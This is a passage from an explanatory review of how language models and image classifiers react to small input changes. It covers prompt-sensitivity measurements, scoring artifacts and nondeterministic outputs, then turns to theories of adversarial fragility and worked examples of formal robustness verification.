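Suppose a model answers four questions in four wordings each, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It gets the first question right every time, the second and third right twice each, and the fourth wrong every time. Half of the 16 scores are 1, so the total variance is 0.25. The questions' averages are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the variance between them is 0.125. The variances within the questions are 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, which average 0.125. Prompt sensitivity therefore accounts for half of the total variance, so the model's brittleness score is 50%.

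The brittleness score is the share of the total variance that lies within questions, so it can be high even for a model that seldom changes its answers. Suppose a second model always gets nine questions out of ten right and gets the tenth right in half of its wordings. The variance within questions is 0.025 and the total is 0.0475, which gives a score of 53%. This is worse than the first model's score, although the second model's results vary with wording on only one question in ten, compared with one in two for the first.

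Romanou and colleagues report that prompt sensitivity accounted for roughly half of the variance in most open-weight models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. These figures are shares of variance, not the proportion of answers that changed.

Each model answered each version of a question only once, so the measured prompt sensitivity includes any differences between the answers a model would have given to the same version on repeated tries. Romanou and colleagues therefore treat the prompt share as an upper bound.

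They also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its results may not hold for the way many people use it. But reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly on three harmful word-level changes. It lost an average of 2.8 points when it answered directly and 2.4 when it wrote out its reasoning first.

### How much comes from the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that researchers have mistaken flaws in scoring for flaws in models. Many studies of multiple-choice questions compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the options and count the most likely one as its choice, without looking at a written answer. Other studies use a program that searches the written answer for a fixed pattern. Either method can mark a model wrong when a reader would accept its answer.

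Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates that differed in instruction wording and option layout. Under the probability method, Gemma 2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model read the written answers and compared them with the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. This change in scoring also raised the average correlation between the templates' rankings of four open-weight models from 0.30 to 0.92.

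This objection weakens the early evidence because Sclar and colleagues relied mainly on the probability method, which may have caused some of their largest spreads.

It affects Brittlebench less, because the models could reason freely before writing the letter of their answer between two tags, and a program read only the letter. That avoids the problem with probabilities, but a right answer outside the tags still counts as wrong. With worked examples in the prompt and quotation marks around it, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%, about half of what blind guessing would score, so it probably often failed to answer in the required form. The same failure may explain part of its 21.6-point loss without worked examples. On unchanged questions, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored below the much smaller Qwen3 32B, so the test setup may have lowered their scores too.

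The two studies largely agree about rewording. In Brittlebench, paraphrases lowered most models' scores by about a point or less, with GPT-5 the main exception. Hua and colleagues did not test typos or stray spaces, the changes that most lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in Brittlebench.

Their own data also show that a steady average can hide unstable answers, because gains on some questions can offset losses on others. One model answered 50 questions from each of six datasets under all 12 templates, and people graded the answers. Only 73% of the questions had the same verdict, right or wrong, under every template, and only 52% did on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Rigid scoring cannot explain these changes, because people did the grading.

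Tran found the same with slips such as "off" for "of". Average accuracy barely moved, yet about fifty of 1,172 answers changed in each model. Asked "Which off the following is NOT a form of precipitation?", one model switched from wind, which is correct, to snow. (Tran used the probability method, so some of these changes may come from the scoring.)

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) counts a model as reliable on a question only if it answers every paraphrase correctly. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, answered 38.3% of short factual questions correctly in their original wording, but only 25.0% correctly in every paraphrase. For a person who asks a question once, these changes in individual answers matter more than the average accuracy.

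### Models released in 2026

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used lighter damage than Brittlebench. It replaced one letter in every tenth word with a neighbour on the keyboard, so that "explains" might become "expkains". GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, lost an average of 9.3 points across four sets of questions, and 14.7 with its thinking mode on. The test used only 100 questions per set, so chance could account for some of the difference between the modes, but the results give no reason to expect that more reasoning would remove the problem.

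Zhu and colleagues found that the same typos made smaller open-weight models less accurate, but that adding fillers such as "um" and "you know" had little effect. They attribute the loss of accuracy to the way misspelt words break into fragments. On arithmetic problems, most of the failures involved mistyped numbers. A mistyped number can change the right answer, so some of these failures may not be evidence of oversensitivity.

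Wording also appears to affect still newer models on tasks without a single right answer. *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) asked models to describe a creature from another planet, and three other models counted how many of ten features differed in kind from those of Earth animals. GPT-6 Astra's average score ranged from 2.13 to 5.07 depending on the wording of the request, and Claude Opus 5.5's ranged from 3.80 to 6.57. Each average covers only ten descriptions, so chance would produce part of this range.

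In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), Li, Chen and colleagues asked models which of two things to deal with first, such as a dog standing safely in shallow water or an e-book reader that had just fallen in. Paraphrases they had checked for meaning produced no reliable shift in four models' choices.

Neither study measures accuracy, and none of these tests applies Brittlebench's full range of changes to GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5. It is therefore unclear how much accuracy those models lose to typos or stray spaces.

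### When the same prompt gets different answers

A language model can also change its answer when the prompt stays the same. It writes one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. If "yes" has a probability of 60% and "no" 40%, the model will write "no" about two times in five. Lowering a setting called temperature makes the draw favour the most likely tokens, and at zero the software always picks the most likely one.

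Language models often give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, which in principle should make the answers identical. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that, at this setting, outputs differed about a quarter of the time for GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, and under a tenth of the time for Llama 3.1 8B.

The remaining variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it first adds the two small numbers, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

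The order of additions can vary because companies process many users' requests together in batches. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, and a different size can change how the software groups its additions, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains. Other people's requests can therefore slightly change the scores a prompt produces. Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which identified varying batch sizes as the main reason nearly all language-model services give inconsistent outputs.

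Such tiny differences matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely, just as a small change to an image matters only near a decision boundary. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports significant variation for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and almost none for probabilities close to 0 or 1. But once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, so a long answer can diverge completely.

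LMSYS describes serving software that prevents this by keeping the order of additions the same at every batch size. However, users of a commercial service usually cannot choose how it groups requests, and some cannot even set the temperature. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), a study of medical notes, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 rejected the temperature setting when used through Amazon's cloud service.

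Li and colleagues ran each of their 285 prompts four times on recent models, at the lowest reasoning setting they tested. On 92% of the prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol never switched between the two options. The figure was 65% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 62% for GLM 5.3 Flash. On ten simpler prompts that compared two objects, such as a rubber ball and a porcelain cup falling towards a tiled floor, the figures were 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 90% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 100% for GLM 5.3 Flash. This suggests that answers vary less when one option is clearly better, though ten prompts is a small sample.

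A test that runs each wording only once cannot distinguish prompt sensitivity from random variation between runs. If a model has an even chance of getting a question right in any wording, its answers will often differ between wordings even though the wording has no effect. Running each wording several times shows how much the answers vary by chance, and only differences between wordings beyond that are evidence of prompt sensitivity.

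### Repeated runs of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a company's database. An early difference in what it writes can lead to different actions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo (2024) to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 (all 2026). The agents worked on 165 research and file-handling tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from another benchmark, τ-bench.

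Each agent attempted every task five times with the same instructions. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models did not offer that setting, so their results may include ordinary sampling. For a task in which a share p of the runs succeeds, the consistency score is

(2p − 1)²

Five successes or five failures give a score of 1. Four successes out of five give only 0.36, and three give 0.04.

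Consistency was low to modest in all the models, and the newest models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, which makes their runs differ more. The agents tended to take similar kinds of action in each run, but in a different order.

To measure sensitivity to wording, the researchers had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task. They divided the agents' accuracy on the paraphrases by their accuracy on the original instructions and capped the result at 1. The scores differed substantially between models and improved modestly in the latest ones. Tool faults and changes in data formats did little harm to most models, and rewording a request often did more harm than a failed tool.

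This ratio compares averages, so it misses changes that cancel out. If a paraphrase makes an agent fail one task and succeed at another, the ratio stays at 1. The study also used only one agent design for each benchmark, so the results might differ with another design.

Across two years of model releases, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, which improved only slightly. The reliability measure also covered how well agents predicted their own success. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the reliability an agent needs depends on whether a person reviews its work. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks but fails unpredictably at the rest may still be a useful assistant to someone who checks the results, but it may be unacceptable as a system that issues refunds on its own.

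## Why neural networks are so sensitive

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why small input changes can have such large effects, but they have not agreed on one. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. The evidence for language models is more limited, mainly a mathematical property of attention layers and a study of how a model processes paraphrases internally.

### The linear account

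Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that networks behave much like linear functions, so thousands of tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in a score. This explains how a score can change a lot, but not why the change is enough to alter the decision, which also depends on the margin, or how far the score starts from the decision threshold. For example, suppose a linear classifier tells white images from black ones by adding up all the pixel values. Even with 150,528 values, an attacker would have to change them by half their range on average to flip the label. Linearity and a large number of inputs are therefore not enough to make a classifier fragile. Something about what networks learn must also keep their margins small relative to how steeply their scores change.

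The linear account has other gaps. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that it does not explain why repeated searches work better than a single gradient step, which suggests that the curvature of the scores also matters. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write that linearity explains why gradient attacks work, but not which input directions are sensitive.

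### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that ordinary training data contain patterns that predict the label well but are so faint that a small perturbation can reverse them. They call these patterns non-robust features. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so a network learns to use them along with other predictive patterns.

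A small example shows why an accurate classifier would depend on a faint pattern. Suppose it must distinguish two kinds of object using two independent measurements with bell-shaped distributions. The first measurement averages 1 for one kind and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.05 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The sign of the first measurement gives the right answer 84% of the time, and the sign of the second 99.4% of the time. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 125, and it is right 99.6% of the time. But an attacker who can shift the second measurement by 0.1 can swap its two averages, which reduces the classifier's accuracy to about 3%. A classifier that used only the first measurement would still be right about 82% of the time if the attacker shifted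 that measurement by 0.1.

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With the two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0

and robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an attacker has made y · f(x + δ) as small as possible with an allowed perturbation δ. A non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second.

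To test whether such features exist in real images, they trained a network on pictures whose labels looked wrong. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. It still looked like a dog to a person, but they added it to a new training set with the label "cat". They did this for every image, trained a new network on the altered images, and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

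When the wrong labels were random, the new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. If the perturbations had been meaningless noise, it would have learned nothing about how to classify real images. In another version, each class always received the same wrong label, so every dog might be labeled "cat". A network that relied on what people can see would then label a real dog "cat", but this one still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly. On a subset of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with random wrong labels and 64.4% with fixed ones.

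The version with fixed wrong labels is the stronger evidence. With random labels, the perturbations may also shift visible features slightly towards the new class, and a later analysis found that this shift could slightly raise test accuracy. With fixed wrong labels, the visible features point to the wrong class, so the correct answers have to come from the faint patterns.

Ilyas and colleagues also removed non-robust features from the data. They used a network that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on inputs perturbed to raise the network's error. For each training image, they adjusted an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same activity in this network's last hidden layer as the original did. The adjusted images therefore contained mainly the features that the robust network used. A new network trained on them in the ordinary way had good accuracy and a fair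 degree of robustness. When the researchers used an ordinary network to make the adjusted images instead, a new network trained on those images was accurate but had almost no robustness. The researchers changed only the data, so this is causal evidence that the data affects robustness.

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another. The theory also explains this, because networks trained on similar data learn similar faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images perturbed to fool a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

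However, non-robust features cannot explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran has built some that do not use such features, and that a new network trained on them learns nothing that generalizes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots specific to one set of weights.

### Superposition

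The theory of non-robust features describes patterns in the data but does not cover how a network represents them. Superposition is an account of that representation. Each layer of a network outputs a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Features such as "has fur" often correspond to directions in this space, and later layers read a feature's strength from how far the point lies along its direction. A 20-dimensional space has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, so a layer that represents more than 20 features in it must use directions that overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

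A two-dimensional example shows the problem. Suppose five features, A to E, are arrows of length 1 spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If only A is present, the readings are 1 for A, 0.31 for its neighbours B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. The network can remove the false readings by subtracting 0.31 from each reading and replacing negative results with zero. If B and E are present without A, the sideways parts of their arrows cancel, leaving an arrow of length 0.62 in A's direction. The readings are then 0.62 for A and 0.19 for B and E, so the same step leaves A as the only feature, although it is absent from the input.

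Such interference does little harm if the features are rare, because B and E will seldom occur together. But an attacker can choose which features to combine. In a layer with many dimensions, each overlap may be slight, but the attacker can exploit many at once. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others, and an attacker can change the strength of every feature by at most 0.1. The attacker can then change the feature's reading by up to 0.1 + 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.1, compared with only 0.1 if there were no overlaps.

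Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea on a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 units and tries to reconstruct them. They trained 30 versions on data in which each feature was present in 10% to 100% of the inputs. When features were rarer, the network packed more of them into its 20 units, and an attack of a given relative size caused larger errors. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. The one exception to the trend was a dip in vulnerability when the features settled into pairs that pointed in opposite directions.

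Changing how rare the features are also changes the inputs under attack, so the comparison is imperfect. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the effect look smaller than it is. They also ran the reverse experiment and found that adversarial training reduced superposition. Features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary networks as in the robust ones. But the robust networks were often harder to attack than their remaining superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

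Researchers have no way to adjust superposition in a real image classifier, so for ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, and they had to measure superposition indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that try to reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of features. The reconstructions were more accurate for versions of ResNet18 with more adversarial training, which suggests less superposition. In the network's last stage, clean images activated 126 features on average, images altered by a single gradient step activated 128, and images altered by a repeated search activated 351. Repeated searches may work better partly because they exploit interference that a single step misses.

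Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found evidence that a network can become more robust while its superposition increases. They also used sparse autoencoders, but estimated how many features a layer would need if it used them all equally. In ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced this number by up to half in the early layers and increased it up to fourfold in the deep ones. In small networks, it as much as doubled the number on two-class tasks and cut it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help to defend it, while one without has to drop some. Both studies of ResNet-18 depend on how well the autoencoders recover the real features, so neither is conclusive.

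### How the arrangement of features shapes attacks

Stevinson and colleagues studied a task simple enough that they could work out the best attack in advance. In one version, the input is seven numbers, each representing the evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The network has to compress the seven numbers into two dimensions before it answers. Because the right answer is easy to recompute after a perturbation, the researchers counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the right one.

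In such a network, the best way to change the answer from class 2 to class 6, for example, is to adjust each of the seven inputs in proportion to how much its direction overlaps with the difference between the directions of classes 6 and 2. Gradient searches found nearly the same perturbations, with similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 for networks of three sizes, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score 0. When the researchers gave a network as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

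Stevinson and colleagues used the same task to measure how often attacks transfer between networks trained from different random starting weights. When the inputs were unrelated, each network arranged its seven directions differently, and only 5% of the attacks on one network worked on another. When the inputs tended to be active in pairs, 33% worked. When the classes formed a ring and neighbours tended to be active together, 98% worked, because this structure led every network to almost the same arrangement. The researchers changed the arrangement only indirectly, through the correlations in the data, but they also proved that networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks.

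The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which are attention-based image networks, and narrowed the layer just before the class scores. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. For CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers usually have far more than ten dimensions in this layer and are still easy to attack, so overlap between class directions cannot be the main reason. Overlap between features in earlier layers might be, but Stevinson and colleagues did not test this. The effect also appeared in a wide layer when they trained with a strong penalty on large weights, a common technique. The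 number of dimensions the layer really used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

### Why robust training reduces superposition

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects superposition with non-robust features. The study uses the same kind of toy network as Gorton and Lewis, with 100 features and 20 units, but makes 30 features strong by multiplying them by 6 and 70 weak by multiplying them by 0.2. The weak features stand for non-robust ones. After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity that Elimadi tested. Ordinary training dropped none at two of these levels. Dropping features reduced the need for the remaining ones to overlap.

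The design of the data makes this result less surprising. At these settings, the attacks could move an input by a distance of roughly 1, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2, so an attacker could always erase or reverse it. Dropping the weak features also added little to the reconstruction error. In real images, many features probably lie between these extremes. Elimadi's explanation also covers only cases where robust training reduces superposition, not the increases that Bereska and colleagues found.

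### Regions that fill the space of images

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample the set for "cat", they started with random noise and followed the gradient to adjust it until the network's confidence in "cat" passed 90%. The result usually still looked like noise to a person.

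They then measured how many dimensions the samples filled. One of their measures, the participation ratio, uses the variance of the samples in each independent direction:

dimension = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

Variances of 4, 4 and 0 give 64/32, or 2, because the samples spread out equally in two directions and not at all in the third. One CIFAR-10 network had 94.8% accuracy and no robustness to attack. By this measure, the images it assigned to a class filled about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of a class filled about 10. By a different measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, the network's images filled at least 500 dimensions and real photographs about 20.

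A region with more dimensions tends to lie closer to any given point, just as a random point in a room is usually closer to a large sheet than to a thread. In a simplified model, Salvatore and colleagues calculate that the average squared distance from a random image to such a region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region goes from a few dimensions to all 3,072. A squared distance of 50 is still a distance of about 7, while changing every number in the image by 8/255, the usual limit in attacks, moves it by only 1.7. The model therefore explains why more dimensions bring the region closer, but not why such small perturbations are enough.

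The researchers tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of which had been made more robust to different degrees. The more robust networks had regions with fewer dimensions, and random images lay farther from them. Even the most robust networks had regions of about 250 dimensions, as measured by the participation ratio. A few of their lowest-dimensional classes, such as horse and deer, produced samples people could recognise. The researchers also found similarly large regions for CLIP, where a written description defines each class. These regions filled more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and the region for a meaningless string of letters was as large as the one for "a photo of a bedroom".

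These results are correlations, and the sampling method may have produced part of the pattern. The samples start as random noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions. If a network needs only a tiny change to become confident, the finished samples are still almost random noise, so their dimension will be close to the maximum. The high dimension could then be a result of the network's sensitivity rather than its cause. To find out which, someone would have to reduce the dimension directly and see whether the network became more robust.

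### Feature compression

A classifier may also be fragile because it ignores most of the evidence in its input. *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019) argues that a classifier must ignore inessential details to do well on new data, and that this compression makes it fragile. A later mathematical analysis by some of the same researchers, accepted by ICLR and announced by the University of Iowa (2026), shows that a network's worst-case robustness can be far below that of an ideal classifier, and that the weakness can grow with the number of inputs. Ziqing Lu, one of the lead researchers, said the trained network is "effectively only looking at a small subset of meaningful features".

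A neural network could be sensitive to small changes because it relies on too few of its inputs. Suppose two classes differ by 0.1 in each of 10,000 inputs, with no noise. The classes are then a straight-line distance of 0.1 × √10,000 = 10 apart, so a classifier that uses every input can withstand any perturbation shorter than 5. A classifier that uses only 100 of the inputs is just as accurate on clean data, but in those inputs the classes are only 0.1 × √100 = 1 apart, so a perturbation slightly longer than 0.5 can change its answer. With a million inputs, the first classifier could withstand perturbations of up to 50, while the limit for the second would still be 0.5.

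In this example, all the inputs are equally strong and reliable, and the fragility comes entirely from using too few of them. Lu likewise said that non-robust features in the training data were not the only cause of fragility. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) makes the related argument that if a few directions dominate a layer's weights, the layer magnifies changes in those directions most, and an attacker can target them.

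### Which accounts fit together

Most of these accounts are compatible. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that many small changes can add up. Faint patterns, overlapping features or neglected inputs can then determine which changes matter most. The perceptual-manifold account describes the resulting regions and is consistent with any of these causes.

Non-robust features and superposition are partly competing explanations, because they interpret the same experiment differently. Networks can learn successfully from perturbed, mislabelled images, which Ilyas and colleagues take as evidence of faint but useful patterns in the data. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations instead activate combinations of useful features that interfere with one another, and that a new network can learn from these combinations. Stevinson and colleagues likewise argue that the same feature can be robust in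 one network and fragile in another, depending on its direction relative to the decision boundary.

Superposition and feature compression could both explain a network's sensitivity, even though the first involves too many features and the second too few. A network could use only a small part of its input and still have more features than dimensions. The extra features that Bereska and colleagues found after adversarial training would fit the compression account if they mean that the network uses more of the evidence.

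The causal evidence is strongest for non-robust features, because Ilyas and colleagues changed real image data and measured the effect on robustness. Superposition has good causal evidence in toy networks, but in ordinary image classifiers researchers have only changed robustness and observed indirect signs of superposition. The Iowa result is a mathematical argument with supporting experiments, but it does not measure how much of a real network's fragility comes from compression.

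### Why attention has no overall limit

Attention layers are a further source of sensitivity in language models. Brau and colleagues note that attention is the only standard network layer without a finite Lipschitz constant. An attention layer updates each token with a weighted average over all the tokens, and the weights depend on the tokens.

The reason is visible in a case with three tokens, each represented by a single number: t, c and −c. To update the first token, the layer multiplies t by each of the three numbers, which gives t², tc and −tc. It then raises e to the power of each product and divides the results by their sum to get the weights. If t is 0, all three products are 0, each token has a weight of one third, and the output is 0. The slope of the output at this point, as t begins to change, is

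(1 + 2c²) / 3

This slope is 1 if c is 1, 67 if c is 10 and 6,667 if c is 100. With c at 100, moving t from 0 to 0.01 moves the output from 0 to about 57.5, because the weights shift sharply towards the token at 100. A large enough c makes the slope exceed any limit, so the layer has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves the general result with the same kind of case. When one token is at zero, the slope increases with the variance of the others, which has no upper limit.

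A real model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length, so the slope still has a ceiling over the inputs it can receive, and a typo can change the output only by a limited amount. Luo and colleagues report that the known ceilings rise with the length of the text and the size of the numbers. The result makes it harder to prove that a language model is stable, but it does not explain why one typo changes an answer and another does not.

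### Paraphrases that move apart

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, look for an explanation in what happens to two versions of a prompt as they pass through a language model's layers. At each layer, the model represents the prompt by a list of numbers called a hidden state, h. Liu and Chu treat the logarithm of the next token's probability as a function of h and approximate it by its slope, which mathematicians call a first-order Taylor expansion. For two prompts whose hidden states differ by Δh, this gives

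|change in log probability| ≤ ‖gradient‖ × ‖Δh‖

approximately. The two prompts are sure to get similar answers if their hidden states are close together or if the slope is gentle.

Liu and Chu ran 11 models of up to 4 billion parameters on questions in 12 prompt templates that asked for the same thing in different words. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the prompts' hidden states grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The slope became gentler, but not by enough to offset this growth, so the upper limit on the change in the answer rose. In an image classifier that they trained for comparison, pictures of the same class moved closer together through most of the network. They conclude that language models, unlike image classifiers, spread similar inputs apart.

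The distances for the two models are not fully comparable. For the image classifier, all lists of numbers were first scaled to length 1, so no distance could exceed 2. The language model's distance of 70 must therefore come from unscaled hidden states. These often get longer from layer to layer, so part of the increase may come from their length rather than from a growing difference between the paraphrases. The approximation is also least reliable when the hidden states are far apart.

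Liu and Chu also tested whether the distance causes the sensitivity. They ran one version of a prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with that of the other version, and let the model continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, the log probability of the correct answer differed by an average of 2.49 between the two versions before any replacement, a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the hidden state a quarter of the way through the model reduced the difference to 1.66, halfway through to 1.06, and three-quarters of the way through to 0.73, a factor of about 2. All 11 models showed the same pattern.

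This is causal evidence that wording affects the answer through differences in the hidden state. But some of the reduction would occur in any model, since replacing the final hidden state would make the two answers identical. The experiment does not show why training gives paraphrases different hidden states, or whether a model trained to give them similar ones would be as accurate.

The distances match some of the accuracy test results. In most models, typos moved the hidden state farthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then synonym swaps. Liu and Chu, like Zhu and colleagues, attribute the effect of typos to the way misspelt words break into fragments. Within each family of models, those with a higher average limit also tended to change their answers more often between templates, though this is only a correlation across two or three models per family. In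 nearly all the models, the choice of template accounted for more of the variation in the next token's score than the question did.

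## How robustness is proved for a given input

An attack on an image classifier may try thousands of perturbations, but far more are possible. Even if each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can only go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, there are 3^3072 possible images, a number with 1,466 digits. Finding one that changes the decision shows that the network is not robust at the original input. Proving robustness requires covering all the images at once, because no feasible number of failed attempts is enough.

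Engineers can sometimes prove that an ordinary program computes exactly what it should. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out that this is unrealistic for tasks such as recognising cats, because nobody can define a picture of a cat mathematically. Local robustness can be proved without such a definition, because the proof only compares the network's decisions with one another.

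Kwiatkowska and Zhang distinguish two properties of a proof method. It is sound if it never certifies something false, and complete if it always produces either a proof or a counterexample. Many practical methods are sound but incomplete, so they sometimes return "unknown".

### Intervals through a tiny network

Formal verification works out which outputs a network can produce for a whole region of inputs. The toy network from Kwiatkowska and Zhang is small enough to do this by hand. Its four hidden units are

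- a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- c = ReLU(a + 3b)
- d = ReLU(−a + 2b)

and its two scores are c and −2c − d. The first answer therefore leads by 3c + d, which is 13 at the input (1, 0). Does it still lead if each input changes by up to 0.6?

The simplest method carries a lowest and a highest value through each layer:

1. x₁ lies between 0.4 and 1.6, and x₂ between −0.6 and 0.6.
2. x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie between −0.2 and 2.2, so a and b lie between 0 and 2.2.
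3. a + 3b lies between 0 and 8.8, and so does c.
4. −a + 2b lies between −2.2 and 4.4, so d lies between 0 and 4.4.
5. The lead, 3c + d, is at least 0.

A lead of 0 would be a tie, so the method has not proved robustness. The bound became loose in step 3, where the lower limit for c was computed with a and b both 0. They cannot both be 0, because a is 0 only if x₂ is −0.4 or less, and b is 0 only if x₂ is 0.4 or more. The interval for each is correct, but the method treats a and b as independent when both depend on x₂. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

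Splitting the region into cases, according to which ReLU inputs are negative, removes the error:

- If x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both positive or zero, a + 3b equals 4x₁ − 2x₂, which is at least 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4.
- If only x₁ + x₂ is negative, a is 0 and x₂ is below −0.4. Then b is at least 0.8 and c at least 2.4.
- If only x₁ − x₂ is negative, b is 0 and x₂ is above 0.4. Then a is at least 0.8, and so is c.
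- They cannot both be negative, because they add up to 2x₁, which is at least 0.8.

So c is at least 0.4 everywhere in the region, the lead is at least 1.2, and the decision cannot change. The region's corners are a straight-line distance of 0.85 from (1, 0), beyond the radius of 0.74 that the margin formula certified for the same input.

### Why the exact problem is hard

A unit needs splitting only if its input can be either positive or negative within the region. If n units need splitting, there can be up to 2^n cases, or about 10^15 for 50 units. Small regions are easier to check because fewer units need splitting. If the toy network's inputs could change by only 0.4, neither a nor b would need splitting.

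Better algorithms avoid checking most of the cases, but probably not for every network. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Proposed solutions to an NP-complete problem are easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds solutions quickly in every case. A fast method for one such problem would give a fast method for all of them.

Checking a counterexample takes only one run of the network, but finding one can be hard because ReLU units can represent logic puzzles. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and take the condition "A or B or not C". It fails only if A and B are 0 and C is 1, so the unit ReLU(C − A − B) outputs 1 when the condition fails and 0 when it holds. A network that adds up one such unit per condition outputs 0 exactly when all the conditions hold, and a few more units can rule out inputs between 0 and 1. Deciding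 whether such a network ever outputs 0 is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a list of such conditions can all hold together, which is the NP-complete problem 3-SAT.

To split as little as possible, practical verifiers bound each unit by a linear formula in the inputs instead of a fixed interval. For example, ReLU never lowers a number, so a is at least x₁ + x₂ and b is at least x₁ − x₂. So a + 3b is at least 4x₁ − 2x₂, which is at least 0.4, and no splitting is needed.

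Linear bounds can still be loose. If x₁ and x₂ both range from −1 to 1, intervals give an upper limit of 8 for c, and the linear bounds that Kwiatkowska and Zhang use give 7. Splitting gives the true maximum, 6. Branch and bound combines linear bounds with splitting. It computes linear bounds, splits one unit if they don't settle whether the network is robust, bounds both halves and repeats.

### What current verifiers can handle

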